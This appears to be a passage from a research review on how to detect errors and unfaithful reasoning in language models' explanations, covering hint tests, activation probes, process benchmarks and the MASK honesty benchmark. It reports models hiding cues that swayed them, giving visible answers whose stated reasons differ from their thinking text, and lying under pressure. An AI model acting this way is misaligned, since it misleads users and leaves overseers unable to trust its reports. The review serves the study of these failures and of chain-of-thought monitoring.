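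The model correctly answered 62% of a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. Predicting that an answer was right if its explanation was factual, and wrong otherwise, was correct 80% of the time. Predicting from consistency, meaning whether the explanation supported the answer, was less accurate (68%), because a model can support a wrong answer with a false statement. In one case, the text gave the length of a manga series as 24 volumes, but the explanation and the answer both gave it as 64.

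Ye and Durrett could check explanations automatically on an artificial task. Each question gave short facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked who hangs out with a student. They went through the model's five most likely answers and took the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The task is close to a best case for this method, because two true sentences of the right form are almost enough to prove the answer.

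For less tidy tasks, they trained a small calibrator to adjust the model's answer probabilities $p$ using a score $v$ for how many of the explanation's words appeared in the source text:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

The calibrator learns its weights $W$ and $b$ from a few dozen extra labelled questions. On e-SNLI, it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting the probabilities without $v$ gave 65.4%, so the explanation added about three points.

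*ProcessBench* shows that checking only the final answer misses a larger share of flawed solutions on harder problems. In school arithmetic, 200 of the 207 flawed solutions (97%) had a wrong answer. On the hardest set, 500 of 759 (66%) did, in a sample chosen so that half of all answers were wrong.

In the physics study, predicting a wrong answer whenever a solution contained an error, and a right answer otherwise, would have been correct for 213 of the 237 solutions (90%), compared with 65% for predicting that every answer was right. But the people and models who labelled the errors could use the correct answers. Without the correct answers, the average checker caught 62% of flawed solutions and falsely flagged 34% of sound ones. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% and falsely flagged 4%.

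In long chains, a single error is weak evidence because the model may never use it. Doubt expressed by the model may help identify unreliable steps. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics and science chains, 78% of steps were correct when the model commented on them approvingly, 66% when it was unsure and 46% when it was critical.

Many flaws are visible only to someone who knows the subject. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two Qwen models' answers to a medical exam question. Both explanations are fluent and confident and have the same form, but one gets an anatomical fact wrong and so reaches the wrong answer. Other errors leave no sign in the text, so researchers have to look for them in the model's activations.

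### Whether fixing the step fixes the answer

The first false step is not always the one that caused the wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues labeled the first false step because judging which one mattered most would have been less reliable. If most wrong steps are unused, as Lee and colleagues found, correcting one at random usually won't change the answer.

Somov and colleagues edited models' written steps and found that even a correction to the right step may not affect the rest of the chain. If someone changes 196 to 169 in the triangle chain and has the model continue, it will probably reach 30 cm. But it might also have reached 30 cm by writing step 3 again without the correction. A fair test would therefore compare the corrected chain with one that the model restarts after step 2. Without that comparison, a success that came from a second attempt could be mistaken for evidence that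 the diagnosis was right.

### Why omissions escape

Step-by-step checking can miss omissions for the same reason that Park and colleagues' readers missed them. If the triangle chain skipped the hypotenuse and went straight from the two legs to a perimeter of 30 cm, every sentence in it would still be true. *ROSCOE* could look for missing steps only by comparing the chain with a complete reference solution, which users rarely have.

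Benchmarks also differ on whether a missing justification is an error. Zheng and colleagues count it as one if it affects the solution's validity, and Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a claim without enough support. Yeadon and colleagues accept a plausible claim even if the model left out its proof. The same solution could therefore count as flawed in one dataset and sound in another.

One remedy is to stop the checker from supplying the missing reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) prompts the model to act as a strict grader who knows little mathematics, quote a few sentences at a time and never fill in gaps. Barkallah and colleagues' modules have a similar effect, because a missing premise is easier to notice when every module must list its premises. But the model that rewrites the proof could accidentally repair the gap, so they can have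 it compare the new version with the original and undo any differences.

A model that checks proofs too strictly can reject valid ones. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict, and still accepted 112 invalid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

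## When the answer does not reflect what the model knows

A wrong answer can make a model look ignorant of something it knows. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes how the model Step-3.5-Flash answered an anatomy question. The prompt included a claim that an answer key gave option C. In its thinking text, the reasoning it wrote before its visible answer, the model correctly stated that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made option A correct. But it decided to go with C, and its visible answer was only that letter.

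Teaching the model more anatomy would not fix this error. A developer would have to make it less willing to follow a supposed answer key. What a good rationale should reveal therefore depends on whether the model has the knowledge as well as on whether its answer is right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | The fact or method that led to the answer | What kept the model from using its knowledge, such as a slip or a misleading cue |
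| **Knowledge absent** | That the model guessed or took the answer from a cue | Which fact or skill the model lacks |

Latcinnik and Berant's model seemed to get the hostess question right without knowing what a hostess does, so that question belongs in the lower left cell. The bronchus question belongs in the upper right cell, and only the thinking text shows this.

### Three tests of knowledge

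To fill in such a table, researchers need a test for whether a model "knows" something. They mainly use three:

- The model answers correctly when the misleading cue is absent. One right answer could be luck, so *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are right.
- The model can tell right answers from wrong ones when someone asks it to judge them.
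- A probe can tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put these tests on one scale. They give every candidate answer a score $S$ and find how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. With $A^+$ as the right answers and $A^-$ as the wrong ones,

$$K = \frac{1}{|A^+|\,|A^-|}\sum_{a \in A^+}\sum_{b \in A^-}\mathbf{1}\left[S(a) > S(b)\right]$$

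The three tests can give different results. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
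| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", so it fails the first test. It does somewhat better as a judge, and the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, so a developer who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six.

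Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. A model is unlikely to put such a fact in a rationale either. Such knowledge was also hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

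### Hint tests

A hint test uses the first definition of knowledge. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably swayed it, and the researcher checks whether its text mentions the cue. If the first answer was right, the switch is also some evidence that the model had the knowledge and did not use it.

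Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included an authority's opinion and worked examples in which the correct option's position followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

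For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Responses | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4 |
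| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8 |

About a third of these responses had a mention in the answer, while 88% had one in either the answer or the thinking text. The share with a mention only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, but this is less worrying than it sounds because many were a single letter and gave no reasons at all. A case from DeepSeek-R1 is more worrying. The hint favoured the claim that catheters are less likely to become encrusted in diabetic patients. In its thinking text, the model wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. In its visible answer, it wrote that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, with fewer of the minerals that cause encrustation. This argument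 did not appear in the thinking text, so the answer gave readers a false account of why the model chose that option.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Young counted every response that matched the hint, which could include some where the model would have made the same mistake without it. The search terms included "unauthorized" and "professor" but also "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear in a long chain for other reasons. The search could also miss a paraphrase of the hint.

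The choice of detector can reverse a conclusion. In the keyword search, models mentioned hints that gave a professor's opinion in both texts 58.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of hint. In *Lie to Me*, where a language model judged much the same responses, such hints had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates (53.9%). Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and their agreement on this type of hint was as low as a kappa of 0.06.

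How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports acknowledgement rates above 80% for hints that supplied a correct equation, 17–47% for a user's opinion and only 1–3% for a leaked answer. The rate for one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat another. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than other models did, even after allowing for false positives.

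### Asking models to disclose hints

If models leave hints out of their rationales, an obvious remedy is to tell them to report any they see. Mehta (2026) tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, using hints that all pointed to wrong options.

Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure isn't comparable with Young's, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no need to mention it. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag.

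Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of trials, they said they had noticed one. Mehta concludes that they deliberately left the hints out, but asking about hints suggests to the models that there was one. Mehta also lists 382 answers that followed a hint without mentioning it, and classes 317 of them as denied when asked. Both figures can be right only if, in most of those cases, the model said it had noticed the hint but denied that the hint had influenced it.

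Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned hints by only 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling them to check for hints and report what they found raised it to 100% in the main experiment and 85–90% in a later one with more kinds of hint. But models given this instruction also reported hints in 150 of 220 questions that contained none (68.2%).

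The software that counted these reports looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it could have counted a reply like "I notice no hints" as a false report. Mehta did not check the software against human judgements, and the true rate of false reports may be lower. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions were not matched across conditions, which may account for some of the difference.

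### Detecting errors from activations

Asking a model about its errors depends on what the model is able and willing to write. A probe avoids this by using the activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and recorded the activations $h$ at the end of each chain. They trained a probe to estimate the probability of a wrong answer:

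$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Method | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at the end of the chain | 0.95 |
| Agreement among answers | Five separate chains | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.67 |
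| Probe | Activations after the first step | 0.79 |
| Text classifier | Words of the first step | 0.59 |

The model's average confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones, so a user could hardly have used it to tell them apart. In 65% of wrong chains, the model gave a confidence of at least 4 while the probe's estimated chance of an error was above one half.

Using only the first step of the chain, the probe scored 0.79 and the text classifier scored 0.59. The probe's score of 0.95 should not be compared with the classifier's 0.59, because it uses the full chain. The full-chain score also depends on the sample, since the probe scored only 0.80 on the 89 problems used to compare positions in the chain.

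The text classifier was also weak because it used word frequencies and could not work through the mathematics. It had little chance of detecting that $25 + 144 = 196$ is false. The gap shows that the activations contained information that this classifier couldn't get from the text. A capable language model might have extracted more from the same step.

### Error awareness or just a hard problem?

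A probe could predict wrong answers by detecting that a problem is hard, which wouldn't show that the model knew which of its answers were wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything, and the probes could still predict whether the answer would be right.

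To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average score was 0.48 for wrong chains and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the probe's scores. But only 18 problems had both kinds of chain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45, and for a version of DeepSeek-R1 there was no significant difference.

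Another of their experiments supports the objection. They sampled 12 chains per problem and picked the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. On 88% of problems, at least one chain was right, so a probe that reliably separated right chains from wrong ones on the same problem should have done much better. Most of the probe's high AUROC probably came from separating easy problems from hard ones.

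Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty more directly. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a mistake in an earlier step, for example by adding one to the right result. The flawed and clean versions came from the same problem, so difficulty could not separate them. Probes detected the planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, and above 0.91 for kinds of mistake absent from the probes' training data.

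However, the same probes could not predict whether the mistake would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The models' wording did not predict this any better. Four of the five set-ups expressed no doubt in any of their 258 outputs. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave scores near the top or bottom of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

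Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on wrong final answers, whereas Goel and colleagues trained theirs on planted mistakes and then tested whether it could predict wrong answers without further training. A probe trained directly on wrong answers might have done better. The planted mistakes were also visible in the text, so anyone who checked the arithmetic could have found them without the activations.

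Neither study shows that the signal controls the answer. When Goel and colleagues had models rewrite the flawed step, the probes flagged errors far less often, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. Yuan and colleagues pushed activations away from the "error" direction and gained at most four points. In both cases, the probe may be detecting a sign of faulty computation that the model doesn't use and could not put into words.

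### Knowledge lost at the last step

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Sometimes a much simpler measurement does nearly as well as a probe.

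The researchers then looked at the model's own preference for "YES" over "NO", before it chose a word. With $\ell$ as the model's score for each word, the margin is

$$m = \ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers "YES" whenever $m$, the margin in favor of "YES", is above zero. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2, the model accepts both. The actual margins were all positive, but they still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe outperformed the margin by only 0.008.

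The small model knew nothing about these conclusions by the first test of knowledge, but it knew a good deal by the other two, and most of that knowledge was available in its output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues found almost no knowledge to recover, however, when the model had to follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid. The probe scored only 0.58 on that task, so a wrong answer there probably did reflect missing knowledge.

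When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probe in one comparison (0.95 against 0.82). Many wrong answers were visibly incomplete fragments. Similarly, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe with finding internal information only if it beats a classifier that uses features of the prompt, such as the question's length, subject and date.

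### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model that can recognise a bad answer may be unable to say what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write answers, judge whether an answer was flawed and write a critique naming the flaw. One answer described a story about "King Steve" as set in a medieval kingdom. The useful critique was that the story is set in the video game Minecraft. This tells the reader far more than a verdict that the answer is flawed.

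To compare the last two abilities, they sampled two answers to each question. In one condition, the model's yes-or-no judgement decided which answer to keep. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. The difference in the quality of the chosen answers is the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{quality}(\text{chosen by judgement}) - \text{quality}(\text{chosen by critique})$$

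If the answers chosen by judgement were perfect 48% of the time and those chosen by critique 44%, the gap would be four percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the model can detect problems that it doesn't explain well enough for people to act on.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a logic task in which the model had to make a set of conditions true. The gap was negative for addition and for a reading comprehension task. Larger models did not clearly have smaller gaps. Even so, people who had critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries.

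A model can show a positive gap without having an explanation to give. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without identifying the flaw. A probe might detect a wrong answer in the same way. In both cases, the honest rationale might be "this looks like the kind of answer that is often wrong", which would warn readers but not help them find the error.

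### Separating belief from statement

A model that can state what it knows may also say something else under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking about the same fact in two ways. Neutral questions establish the model's belief $B$, and a pressure prompt gives it a reason to say something false and elicits a statement $S$. The benchmark counts $S$ as a lie if $S \neq B$, whether or not $B$ is true.

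For example, a model asked a neutral question might say that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, then write a press statement that puts it below 5%. If it gave the lower figure both times, it would be inaccurate but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues repeat the neutral question to check that the belief is stable. They don't count a case as a lie if the answers are inconsistent or if the model avoids the issue under pressure.

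The study tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models listed, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). An accuracy score would therefore have rated these models higher without detecting that they lied more.

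Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This test is better evidence of what the model knew than Mehta's follow-up question, because it covered both honest and dishonest statements and the model had to tell them apart.

The benchmark doesn't separately check whether a model intended to deceive, because the researchers built that intention into the scenarios. A model playing a press officer may treat a false statement as part of the role. If a model gives the same false answer to the neutral questions, the test will record that answer as its belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which later used the benchmark, describes one category that avoids this last problem. In that category, the prompt privately gives the model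 the facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else, so researchers don't need to ask what it believes.

Telling models to be honest helped but did not solve the problem. In Ren and colleagues' tests, adding such an instruction raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 8.8 and 12.2 points. Changing the models' internal representations raised the scores by 13.1 and 6.6 points.

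### Missed cases and false alarms

From Mehta's totals, we can count the false alarms and misses a user would have had by treating every mention of a hint as a sign of a compromised answer. Models mentioned the hint in 2,780 of 5,788 trials but followed it in only 899 of those (32%), so the other 1,881 would have been false alarms. Models also followed the hint in 382 (13%) of the 3,008 trials where they didn't mention it, so the user would have missed 30% of the 1,281 answers that followed a hint.

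These totals include the trials in which Mehta demanded disclosure, where every response mentioned the hint. Such a demand would cause more false alarms if few questions contained hints. For example, if 100 of 1,000 questions contained hints, a model that reported all of them and also reported hints in 68.2% of the other 900 would raise 614 false alarms. Only 14% of its reports would be correct. There would be far fewer false alarms if most of the 68.2% came from errors in the counting software.

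Access to the thinking text would reduce missed cases, since Young's models left the hint out of both texts in only 11.8% of the responses that matched it. But the study included no responses in which the model resisted the hint, so it gives no false alarm rate. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the Anthropic researchers' similar conclusion that monitoring a chain can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

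Yuan and colleagues found that comparing the answers from five separate chains was a better way to detect ordinary mistakes, made without a planted cue, than using the model's stated confidence. This method doesn't require access to the activations, but it would miss an error that the model makes every time.
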